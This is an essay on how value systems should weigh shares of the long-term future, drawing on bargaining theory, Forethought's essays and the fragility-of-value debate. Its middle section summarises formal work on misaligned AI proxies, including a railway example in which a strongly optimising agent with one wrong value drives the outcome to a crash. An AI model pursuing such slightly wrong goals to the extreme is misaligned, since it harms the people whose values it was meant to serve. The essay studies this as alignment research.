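# Fragile Values and Compromise: What a Future Shared Between Value Systems Is Worth to Each

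## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People disagree about what would make the long-term future good, and none of them is likely to decide alone how it goes. This raises a question in ethics and decision theory: if several value systems shape the future together, how much is that future worth by the standards of each? A value system, or view, is a way for a person or group to rank possible futures. A blended future is one that several value systems shape, whether their holders divide resources, merge their aims or live in one society.

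Suppose two groups will together control everything a civilisation from Earth can reach. The hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience matters, and would like to fill the galaxies with blissful beings. The pluralists think that a good life also needs knowledge, friendship and achievement, and would consider a galaxy of blissful machines wasted. The groups can share the future, or each can try to take all of it.

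Which course is better for the hedonists depends on how much they value getting half the galaxies. Half the galaxies might give them half of what they want. If a few star systems full of bliss would nearly satisfy them, half is almost as good as everything. But on some views half is close to worthless, either because the other half spoils it or because the only compromise available is a mixture that neither group would have chosen.

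### A scale for the value of futures

To say that one future is half as valuable as another, we need a scale of value. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-term future, uses gambles to define one. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has value 0. The best feasible future has value 1. This is the future humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over how things could go, and it need not be perfect.

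The value of any other future F is the probability p at which, according to the view in question, F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. So a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a fair coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Forethought calls a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

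A future can score low on this scale without being bleak. A Forethought essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, and Earth is restored to a natural paradise. In one illustration, the essay puts the value of this future at 0.8 on a view that sets a low ceiling on how good things can get, and at 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling, because nearly all the reachable galaxies stay empty. The scale also measures only which prospect is better, so someone can rank a gamble above a sure thing and still think it wrong to take that gamble on other people's behalf. Each view has its own scale, so adding 0.5 for the hedonists to 0.5 for the pluralists requires a further assumption about how the two scales compare.

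Some views do not fit on the scale because it relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which a ranking of gambles can be expressed in numbers. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Anyone who finds some futures incomparable rejects this. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness could justify even the smallest chance of torture rejects another axiom, continuity. Other views deny that futures can be better or worse impartially, as opposed to better or worse for somebody. Forethought sets such views aside without calling them unreasonable. Many non-consequentialist views do fit, since a view can rank all outcomes and still deny that one should always bring about the best. For the views that do not fit, half the future may have no numerical value.

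### Share and curvature

A share, s, is the fraction of all usable resources that one value system controls, and V(s) is the value of that share by that system's standards. The scale sets V(1) = 1 for full control and V(0) = 0 for no control. The second value assumes that a future controlled entirely by other value systems is worth the same as extinction. This is often false, since such a future can contain much that one likes or abhors, but it keeps the first comparisons simple.

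Proportional value means that V(s) = s. For example, if every dose of a vaccine costs the same, half the budget buys half the doses. Views on which value rises in proportion to the resources put to their best use are called linear, and the textbook example is total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On a linear view, a small share can be worth very little. Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

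Value is concave in share when half the resources give more than half the value. For example, a household in a drought uses the first half of its water for drinking and cooking, and the second half for the lawn. The essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children or enjoying the admiration of one's peers, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. It holds that the mundane values are so concave that 1% of the cosmos is 99% as good for them as all of it.

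Value is convex in share when half the resources give less than half the value. Bridges and rail lines are everyday examples, because they are of little use except in large lumps. The legal scholar Fennell (2020) calls such things "lumpy goods", a term from economics. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a view about the future on which a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, so that half the matter in the universe yields only a quarter of the value.

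*The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, a commentary on Fennell's work, traces lumpiness either to goods that nobody can divide, such as a pet dog, or to preferences that jump when a quantity passes some cutoff. The second source matters more for cosmic resources. Galaxies are easy enough to divide between owners, but under some value systems a share below a certain threshold could still be worth very little. How much half the resources are worth then depends on where the threshold lies. Similarly, half of a town's budget buys a whole bridge if the bridge costs a third of the budget, but nothing useful if it costs the full budget.

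Because gambles define the value scale, V already reflects a view's attitude to risk, and its shape also determines how the view ranks a sure share against a chance at everything. A fair coin flip for the whole future is worth 0.5, given that losing is worth 0. A view whose value is concave in share prefers a guaranteed half to that flip, a convex one prefers the flip, and one with proportional value ranks them equally.

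### Ways to blend

"Half the future" can describe quite different arrangements, and the same view may put very different numbers on them.

The simplest way to share a future is to divide it into separate territories, each run by one value system according to its own values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of a majority with common-sense values and a minority of total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians get every other accessible galaxy. Each side gets a future very close to its best possible one, because the majority's value is concave in its share, so more galaxies would add little, and the utilitarians lose only one galaxy in billions. *Stratified Utopia* arranges the territories as shells around Earth, with everyday values in the innermost shells and stranger ones further out.

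In one mixed society, by contrast, the groups live together and the same resources serve both. This could work well if there are hybrid goods, which are single uses of resources that two value systems both rate highly. In an example from Forethought that would suit the hedonists and pluralists, one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, so they could create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. Such a society might be worth 0.9 to each group, far more than a division of the galaxies. But it might be worth very little if the most efficient use of resources is highly specific on each view, because a being that is a compromise between the two designs may then have little value on either view.

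The groups can also write a merged objective, one goal that combines their value systems, and pursue it with all resources. For example, they might add the two value scores with equal weights. Equal weights do not guarantee equal shares, though. The sum may be highest when everything goes to a third use that each group rates fairly well, or when one group gets nearly everything.

In a lottery for the whole, the groups draw lots and the winner shapes the entire future, without blending in the other groups' values. The groups share only the chance of winning. People have used lotteries to settle disputes over things that are hard to divide. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) mentions Mafia dons who avoided destructive internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. A lottery differs from a contest, in which a party tries to seize the whole future,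 because a contest destroys resources and a lottery does not, even when the odds of winning are the same.

### The ordinary case for compromise

Fearon, a political scientist, asked why states ever fight when both sides know war is costly. In his example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

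The same reasoning applies to the hedonists and the pluralists. Suppose they are evenly matched, a contest between them would destroy 10% of the prize, and the loser would get nothing it values. The contest is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to each side. An equal division of the galaxies is worth 0.5 to each if value is proportional to share, so both do better by dividing, and each should accept any share above 0.45. Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion about rival ideologies, using an example in which compromise is worth 60 to each side and fighting is worth 50. More generally, suppose a side would win a contest with probability p, and the contest would destroy a fraction c of the prize's value. That side should prefer a share s to the contest whenever V(s) is greater than p(1 − c).

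Fearon's result rests on three assumptions that he considered mild. There is a true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The issue is divisible. The parties like a sure half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing, meaning that value is proportional to the share received or concave in it. Fearon thought exceptions to the last assumption were rare among heads of state, since a leader who violated it would resemble a compulsive gambler. He also doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can usually pay each other off or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) later argued that even an indivisible issue leaves room for a bargain that both sides prefer to war. A lottery with the same odds as the war gives each side the same chance of winning and spares both the damage.

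### Where fragility enters

The assumption about curvature is fairly safe for states and money, but much less so for views about the whole future. A view can be convex in share because of what its holder cares about, even if the holder has no taste for gambling. Suppose that half the future is worth only 0.05 to the hedonists. The contest is still worth 0.45 to them, so fighting is now better than sharing, by a factor of nine. The table compares three views that differ only in how much value they place on an equal split, assuming the contest destroys 10% of the value that the winner would otherwise have had.

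| Option | Half is worth 0.9 | Half is worth 0.5 | Half is worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Contest at even odds | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lottery at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With half worth 0.05, a contest would have to destroy 90% of the prize before an equal split became as good. Even a side with only a 6% chance of winning would do slightly better to fight than to accept half. But the lottery beats the contest in every column, so even a side that gets almost nothing from a half share has a reason to look for a peaceful way to settle who gets the whole. The loser of a draw might not hand over the galaxies, however.

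Much therefore depends on whether any plausible view belongs in the last column. The main reason to think one does is the claim that value is fragile, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized. On this claim, a future that lacks even one important component of what people care about may be worth almost nothing. Forethought draws a related distinction between fussy views, which count few likely futures as mostly great, and easygoing views, which count many. Neither idea yields the figure of 0.05 without more argument. Hedonists with an extremely exact idea of the best experience are fussy, but if their value is linear and they fill half the galaxies with exactly that experience, they still get 0.5. The same hedonists might get 0.05 from a mixed society that reproduces the experience slightly wrongly everywhere.

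Fragile values also do not imply that futures are either superb or worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines three grounds for expecting such a split: that any surviving society will converge on a near-best form, that value has an upper bound, and that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others. It finds all three inadequate. The third is closest to fragility, but it falls short because territory can be divided. However much better a view's best use of resources is than the rest, 10%, 40% or 70% of the galaxies can be devoted to that use.

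To judge a particular case, one has to establish which fragility claim is being made, whether it applies to the view in question, what a partial share is worth on that view, and how the blending would be done, in that order. It makes sense to compare a compromise with an attempt to win only after answering these questions. Doubt about one's own values comes last because it can change the estimates for both options.

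## What the claim that value is fragile says, and whom it applies to

Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the long-term future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. They must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

### One missing dimension

The essay's examples are minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom, the wish not to repeat itself, might work out the best possible experience and replay it across the reachable universe until the end of time. Another might seek the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they match reality, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or found the perfect lover when it had done neither. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with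 nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not quite know whether such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky thinks more than one value is essential to a good future, but not that every value is. In a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and holds that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few things. The claim therefore leaves room for good futures that look nothing like the present. Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, but he denies that one would come about unless someone with suitable values worked towards it.

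His reason is that values such as boredom are not universal features of intelligence. Any capable agent explores its options for a while, because it might find a better one. Once further search is no longer worthwhile, most possible agents would settle on the best option they had found and repeat it. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. An agent that wants only paperclips, Yudkowsky's stock example, would have no motive to start valuing novelty, since a more interesting universe would contain fewer paperclips.

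*Value is Fragile* mostly states its conclusion. Yudkowsky writes that a full defence would draw on about 75% of his earlier posts, and he leaves most of it out. His examples make it plausible that dropping a whole dimension of value can ruin the future. They are weaker evidence about an agent that has every dimension but gets some slightly wrong. He also doesn't specify how hard an agent must push for its aims before the damage occurs.

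### Why strong optimisation matters

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the claim more exactly, using the idea of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. He defines value as fragile if the best available long-term outcome according to a slightly wrong utility function is probably almost worthless according to the right one. This definition concerns the outcome that the wrong function ranks highest, which an agent reaches only by maximizing that function.

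The hedonists and the pluralists would agree about a great deal on Earth today. Both would treat depression and end hunger, because people who are starving or in despair have little bliss and little chance to learn or make friends. Given a galaxy and mature technology, the hedonists would look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most bliss, and they would eliminate friendship if the matter it takes up could produce more bliss in another form. So two aims can agree across all the options people normally face and still have very different optima. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure.

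Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model the effect in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Humans give each state of the world x a value f(x), and an agent gives it a value g(x). The number k is the agent's optimising power. In one version, the agent multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. When k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most.

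Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. Humans give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to one train making a needless turn, depending on which train it is, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. The agent agrees about everything except the crash, which it values at 1. Suppose that the crash starts with a probability of 1% and the other three states with 33% each. The formula then gives these results:

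| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 38% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.00 |

A little optimisation helps because the agent mostly shifts probability from the slow routes to the fast one, so anyone who saw it only at k = 10 would judge it an improvement. With more power, however, its single error determines the outcome.

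Very different values lead to different choices even without strong optimisation. Someone who wants paperclips and someone who wants happy people will disagree about how to use the first tonne of steel. But for values that differ only slightly, the argument depends on strong optimisation, and it is an open question whether the future will contain it. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which picks an action from the top few per cent instead of always taking the best. A group that shapes its own galaxies has less reason to limit optimisation, because a less optimised future is worse by its own standards.

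### How small an error is enough

Cross and colleagues describe earlier formal work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), which treated human value as a combination of attributes and found conditions under which every agent whose aims omit one attribute causes a catastrophe. The intuition is that attributes compete for resources. The agent considers resources used on the omitted attribute wasted, so it moves them elsewhere and the attribute falls. Neth (2026) found the result insightful but objected that an agent's aims might respond to every attribute and still be wrong because they are simpler than human values.

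Cross and colleagues therefore ask what happens when researchers cannot make an agent's values identical to human values but can guarantee that the two are similar in a specific and demanding way. A value function that meets the guarantee is a proxy. A proxy is catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and the agent's method of optimising. Cross and colleagues study three such guarantees.

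In a world with finitely many states, the guarantee caps the fraction of states on which the agent and the humans disagree. Suppose humans rate no state as perfect, meaning 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and do not rate all states the same. Then a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as the cap allows a single error. One such proxy matches the human values everywhere except the worst state, which it scores 1. The railway agent is a proxy of this kind. It is wrong about one state in four, so any cap of 25% or more allows it. Each further switch doubles the number of configurations. With 20 switches there are more than a million, and to rule out such a proxy the researchers would have to keep the error rate below one in a million.

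If humans rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic agent must undervalue all of them as well as overvalue a terrible one, since otherwise it might end up in a perfect state. If humans rate 99 states out of 1,000 as perfect and use at least three different scores overall, a catastrophic agent must misjudge at least 100 states, so capping errors at any level below 10% of states rules it out. By the same logic, an easygoing view, which rates many states as perfect, is less vulnerable to this sort of error than a fussy one. The cap does not rule out all harm, because an agent that gives the same top score to a perfect state and a terrible one could end up in either.

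When states vary continuously, as the positions of atoms do, no guarantee of this kind is strict enough. The guarantee here caps the probability that the agent's score for a randomly drawn state differs from the human score by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that for every continuous human value function with scores from 0 to 1, a catastrophic proxy exists for any nonzero tolerance and cap, however small. Their construction adds a very narrow spike at the state humans like least and makes a few other adjustments so that the agent scores that state above every other. Random draws almost never land on the spike, so the proxy meets the guarantee, but a powerful optimiser will find it.

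The remaining guarantee is the most relevant to compromise, because people who share a future often agree on what is good but disagree on how much of one good to give up for another. In this framework, the agent cares about every attribute that humans care about and always prefers more of each, but it can be wrong about the rates at which to trade them off. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible combinations at which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes cannot grow without limit, every point on the frontier is the favourite of some such agent. So in the worst case, the agent drives the world to the frontier point humans like least.

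They illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Its budget can buy many cheap meals or fewer good ones. To put numbers on the example, let m stand for meals and q for satisfaction, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The owners value 2q + m, and the agent values q + 2m. If the two goods trade off one for one, so that m + q = 1, the agent puts everything into the number of meals. The owners get 1 instead of the 2 they would get if everything went into satisfaction, so they lose half the possible value even though the agent cares about both of the things they value.

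The loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the first improvements in quality require little sacrifice and later ones require more, so that the frontier bulges outwards along the quarter circle m² + q² = 1. The same agent now chooses m = 0.89 and q = 0.45, and the owners get 80% of their maximum. A different agent that also wants more of both goods could still choose the end of the curve where satisfaction is zero, which would leave the owners with about 45%. For human value to fall all the way to its minimum, the frontier must contain a point that does not beat any other feasible point on every attribute at once. Cross and colleagues regard such shapes as possible but unnatural, and they say the same of shapes that rule out even partial catastrophes.

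### What counts as a small difference

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues are clear that the theorems do not show how likely such proxies are. The spike, for example, is an artificial construction that ordinary training may never produce. Estimating the likelihood requires a probability distribution over the value functions an agent might end up with. A natural choice gives simpler functions a higher probability, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and changing the language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

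Value is fragile if a small change in the values that steer the future produces a large change in how good the outcome is. The theorems also show that whether value is fragile depends on how one measures "slightly different". The railway agent's values are close to the humans' if one counts the states on which they disagree, but very far from them if one measures the size of the largest disagreement.

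On that second measure, value is not fragile. Suppose the agent's score never differs from the human score by more than ε in any state. The agent scores its favourite state at least as high as the humans' favourite. Switching to human scores changes the score of each of these two states by at most ε, so the agent's favourite is within 2ε of the best by human standards. With ε = 0.05, humans lose at most 0.1. However, nobody can check every possible state. Testing a sample shows how often two value systems disagree, but it can miss a rare, enormous disagreement.

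The strength of the claim also depends on which errors are realistic. Forgetting consciousness altogether is a large mistake, even if it takes only one line to describe. A system that learned what people value from a vast number of examples would be more likely to have every dimension roughly right. It might also gain power gradually while others kept correcting it, much as courts, voters and competitors now correct companies whose aims differ from the public's. The outcome would then depend on whether the corrections kept pace. A defender of fragility can reply that values that are roughly right by human standards of similarity may not be roughly right in the concepts a very different mind uses. Whether value is fragile is therefore partly an empirical question, which examples of missing dimensions cannot settle.

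Yudkowsky now puts less weight on near misses, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that a recent book of his does not press the old thesis very hard because current technology is too crude to get that close. He expects instead an AI whose aims look partly right in training but are best satisfied by outcomes quite different from those its designers hoped for.

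Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of roughly no value by human standards, but he disagrees about which motivations are this sensitive to small errors. He compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. An odd concept of a cat may be good enough for the first task and fail badly at the second, because only the second pushes the concept to its limit. Similarly, a person who refuses to lie uses honesty to rule out actions and does not search for the most honest action conceivable. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can therefore both be trustworthy in nearly every case that comes up. Carlsmith offers this as a best guess and would like to see more rigorous arguments on both sides.

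If he is right, a bargain between value systems can be less fragile than the values behind it. The hedonists might find the pluralists' ideal galaxy almost worthless and still rely on the pluralists to respect a border. For that, the pluralists must rule out invasion, but they don't have to agree with the hedonists about what to build.

### Whether the claim applies between humans

Although the debate has mostly concerned AI, the general argument isn't specific to machines. Carlsmith points out that the usual theoretical grounds for fragility also predict trouble between humans whose psychologies differ slightly, and even between one person's values at different times. The one relevant difference he sees is that AIs are much less like humans psychologically than humans are like one another. Still, anyone who accepts the prediction for AIs has reason to worry about other people's ideal futures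 too, unless they can explain what makes the AI case different.

For humans, whether fragile value causes conflict depends largely on how their values would develop. If the hedonists and the pluralists had unlimited time and information to think about what matters, they might come to agree. Value could then be extremely fragile without causing any conflict between them, because both groups would be optimising for the same thing. Or they might still disagree, but each find the other's ideal future nearly as good as its own. Value would then be robust even though their views had not converged.

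The conclusion that another person's ideal future would be almost worthless to you depends on three assumptions: that reflection leaves people with different values, that small differences in values lead to very different ideal futures, and that people will optimise hard for some fixed set of values. Those fixed values need not be the ones people would hold on reflection, because a group that stopped thinking early and filled its galaxies with the wrong thing would cause the same loss.

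A group can also care directly about what other groups want. If the pluralists want the hedonists to get some of what hedonism recommends, a future run entirely by pluralists may contain some bliss of exactly the right kind. Carlsmith allows for such cases by granting fragility only for value systems that are not exactly right and do not put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right". How much bliss the hedonists would get depends on how the pluralists combine this concern with their other aims.

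### Many value systems, none of them yours

Suppose now that the hedonists have no power, and that many groups with somewhat different values share it. This variety would not protect the hedonists. If the groups divide the galaxies and each optimises its own territory, each territory is worth little to the hedonists. To people who want neither paperclips nor staples, paperclips in one galaxy and staples in the next are no better than paperclips in both. If the groups instead bargain and adopt a merged objective, they behave like a single agent whose aims still differ from hedonism, so the original argument applies again.

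Hedonists have some reasons to hope for better. With more groups in power, one of them is more likely to have exactly the hedonists' values, although hedonism would then have a share after all. Rivals might also keep one another from going to extremes, but a group with only a tenth of the galaxies can still search for the best use of that tenth. More interestingly, groups that trade, argue and live alongside one another might create things that none of them set out to make, as happens in human societies. To answer the fragility claim this way, one would have to explain why these by-products should be good by hedonist standards in particular.

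### What the claim leaves open about a share

All these versions of the claim apply to a future, or a part of one, that other values control. They do not cover how much half the galaxies would be worth to the hedonists if hedonists ran that half exactly as they wished. Carlsmith's exception for value systems that give some weight to exactly the right thing limits the claim in the same way.

The difference is easy to see on a linear view that is also separable, meaning that each region counts independently of the others. Let v be the value, by hedonist standards, of a whole future that the pluralists optimise for their own values. If the hedonists control a share s and the pluralists control the rest, the future is worth

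V(s) = s + (1 − s)v

to the hedonists. If v is 0.6, an equal split is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If value is fragile and v is close to 0, the split is worth 0.5. So fragility takes away the bonus the hedonists would have got from the pluralists' half and leaves their own half untouched. It supports the simplifying assumption that a future with no share is worth 0, and on this view the result is ordinary proportional value.

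Fragility also lowers the value of a contest, because the hedonists might lose it. If the earlier contest is at even odds and destroys 10% of the value whoever wins, then with v at 0.6 it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the hedonists, against 0.8 for the split. With v at 0, the figures are 0.45 and 0.5, as before. Sharing is better in both cases, by the same ratio. For half the galaxies to be worth only 0.05 to the hedonists, their view would need some further feature, such as a threshold above one half or a whole-world condition, meaning a requirement that must hold everywhere before they count the future as good.

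Fragility can still affect the hedonists' own half if they do not fully control it. For example, if a treaty lets a joint committee design the beings who live there, the result may be no better for the hedonists than the mixed society that reproduces a slightly wrong version of their favourite experience everywhere.

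## How to find what a partial share is worth to a value system

To find out how much a partial share is worth to a value system, one can ask its holders whether they would trade a guaranteed half of all usable resources, to use exactly as they like, for a fair coin flip that gives them all the resources or none. Indifference suggests that they value resources linearly. Refusing the trade suggests a concave view, and accepting it suggests a convex one.

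Changing the odds shows exactly how much a partial share is worth. If the hedonists would swap their half for any chance of the whole above 30%, but not for any chance below 30%, half is worth 0.3 to them. The table applies this test to four simple views.

| Value of a share s | Value of half | Value of a tenth | Guaranteed share as good as the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 0.71 | 0.32 | 25% |
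| s | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| s² | 0.25 | 0.01 | 71% |
| 1 for everything, 0 for anything less | 0 | 0 | none below 100% |

The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes an agent even more willing to gamble than one with value function s². Its value doubles with each extra unit of resources, so if it held 90 units out of 100, it would risk them all for any chance better than 1 in 1,024 of getting all 100. The essay also suggests that concavity is common because people do the most worthwhile things first, and the best opportunities run out. This is true of restoring a planet or raising a family, but much less true of hedonism, since the billionth galaxy of bliss contains as much bliss as the first.

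Testing only a half share can mislead. If a view has V(s) = 3s² − 2s³, half is worth exactly 0.5, so its holders would be indifferent between a guaranteed half and the coin flip, and the view would look linear. But a quarter is worth only 0.16 to them, and three quarters is worth 0.84. It therefore helps to repeat the test at other sizes, comparing a guaranteed share s with a probability s of getting everything.

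People may also refuse the coin flip for reasons unrelated to what half is worth to them. They may think it wrong to gamble with other people's future, or they may be thinking of money, where each extra dollar matters less the more they have. Fear of what a rival would do with everything is less of a problem, because a linear view still tests as linear however bad the rival is. Suppose the hedonists think a wholly pluralist future would be worse than extinction, at −0.2, and that each galaxy counts independently. Half the galaxies is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and so is the coin flip.

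Most people's first reaction to such gambles suggests that their values are very concave. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online summary of Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, offers a choice between the common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The utopia intuitively seems much better, although it leaves nearly all reachable resources unused. The summary concludes that this intuition is mistaken. People do often ignore scale, for example when they say how much they would give to charities of very different reach. But some may not care much about distant galaxies, in which case the intuition accurately reflects their values.

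### Fussy and easygoing views

The distinction between fussy and easygoing views concerns the whole future when nobody steers it, so it answers a different question from the coin flip. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about what is best. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely under these conditions (below about 1%). The more likely they are, the more easygoing the view.

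On a linear view, the value of a future is the fraction of resources in use multiplied by the average efficiency of that use, where the best possible use has an efficiency of 1. Both numbers have to be high for a future to be mostly great. A civilisation that used every galaxy at 40% efficiency would fall short, with a value of 0.4, and so would one that used 60% of the galaxies at 80% efficiency, with a value of 0.48.

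Forethought expects high efficiency to be rare because a few uses of resources are probably worth far more than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are distributed this way. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is weak evidence about what a civilisation could build from a galaxy. A better reason is that matter can be arranged in so many ways. If each parcel of resources counts independently, some arrangement yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be the size of a planet or a sugar cube. A civilisation that isn't looking for it is unlikely to build it everywhere.

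Linear views have the unattractive consequence that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. Putting an upper bound on value can avoid this, because extra galaxies then eventually add almost nothing. But a bound makes a view easygoing only in special cases, depending largely on what the bound applies to.

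Suppose the view applies to the universe as a whole, including any aliens. Let t be the total amount of good in the universe, measured so that 1 is the most a civilisation from Earth could add, and let the universe's value be t/(t + 1), which never reaches 1. If nothing else of value exists, half of our resources achieves 0.67 of what all of them would. If aliens have already created one unit of good, the figure falls to 0.60, and if they have created a thousand, it falls to 0.5002. The view is then practically linear, because humanity can move the total only along a short, nearly straight piece of the curve.

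Forethought concludes that bounded views of this kind are fussy after all, which is true for curves that flatten gradually but not for every curve. Suppose the universe's value is 1 − e^(−t), where t is the total amount of good created and all of our resources would add 1 to it. Half of our resources would then achieve 0.62 of what all of them would, no matter how much aliens have added. Anyone who held this view and believed there were many aliens would have to think that nothing humanity does matters much, since the universe's value would already be close to its maximum.

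Alternatively, the bound can apply to the difference that humanity makes. If the bound is low enough, the common-sense utopia is already mostly great, and value is strongly concave in share. Such a view is easygoing as long as it subtracts bads from goods before applying the bound, but if it counts them separately, even a few bads can spoil the future. Forethought thinks this whole family of views has serious problems. For example, they can favour one option over another even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value in the universe. Forethought therefore judges that most plausible views are fussy.

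A fussy view need not be all-or-nothing about shares, as the example of the hedonists with an exact idea of the best experience showed. Their view is fussy because the outcomes it counts as good rarely happen by accident, but they can bring about those outcomes deliberately in their own half of the future.

How fussy a value system is does not determine its curvature. A religious order might want one monastery to keep an exact liturgy going until the stars burn out. Few likely futures contain that monastery, so the order's view is very fussy, but a single safe planet would give it everything it wants. Abolitionists might ask only that nobody anywhere own another person. If they expect slavery to disappear without special effort, their view is easygoing, but half the galaxies may still be worth nothing to them if slaveholders run the other half.

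### A product of several factors

The claim that value is fragile suggests a formula in which a single failure spoils everything. Forethought proposes a simple one, in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. With N factors, the expected average score is always 0.5, but the expected product is 1/2^N, which halves with each added factor.

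With five factors, the mean value is about 0.03, which is also roughly the 75th percentile. More than half of futures score below 0.01, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. A future can have a high average score across its factors and still have a low value. For example, six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

These numbers make the view fussy by Forethought's standard. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, where the product in this model is 0.64. A mostly-great future must score above half of that, 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures do.

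The result depends heavily on assuming that the factors are independent. A society that thinks carefully about happiness may also think carefully about freedom and diversity. If the five scores always moved together, the mean would be 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Reality is presumably somewhere between full independence and this case.

It is also debatable whether the factors should multiply at all. Forethought compares the future to a life in which everything goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggests that such a life may be closer in quality to a typical life than to the best ones. That seems right, but a typical life is still worth a good deal, whereas multiplying by a score near 0 brings the total close to 0. The comparison supports a milder formula, in which one bad score lowers the total a lot but still leaves much of the value from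 the other factors.

The number of factors matters too. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, one commenter objected that if value depends on very many factors, people will inevitably get several of them wrong. MacAskill agreed for a hundred factors but thought the outlook might be better with five. When the scores are multiplied together, a society that scores 0.95 on every factor gets 0.77 overall with five factors, but only 0.006 with a hundred.

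### Where the multiplication takes place

Suppose the pluralists score each galaxy from 0 to 1 on happiness, knowledge, friendship, achievement and freedom. They multiply the five scores to get the galaxy's value, and average the values of all galaxies to get the value of the future. If they run half the galaxies perfectly and the other half is worthless to them, the future is worth 0.5. If a compromise instead sets every score to 0.5 in every galaxy, each galaxy is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and so is the future. The average level of each score is the same in both cases, but the future is worth sixteen times as much to the pluralists if they run half the galaxies themselves. For the compromise to be equally good, every score would have to reach 0.87 in every galaxy.

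If the pluralists reverse the order of the two operations, they average each factor over all the galaxies and then multiply the five averages. Every average is one half in both futures, so both futures are worth 0.03.

| Future | Multiply within each galaxy, then average | Average over all galaxies, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Half the galaxies perfect, half worthless | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Every factor at one half in every galaxy | 0.03 | 0.03 |

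If the product is taken within each galaxy, value stays proportional to share. If it is a product of averages over the whole world, V(s) = s⁵, which is strongly convex. The pluralists would then need 87% of the galaxies to get half the value, and they would give up a guaranteed half of the galaxies for a coin flip between all and none. So to find what a partial share is worth to someone with multiplicative values, one has to know the region over which those values multiply.

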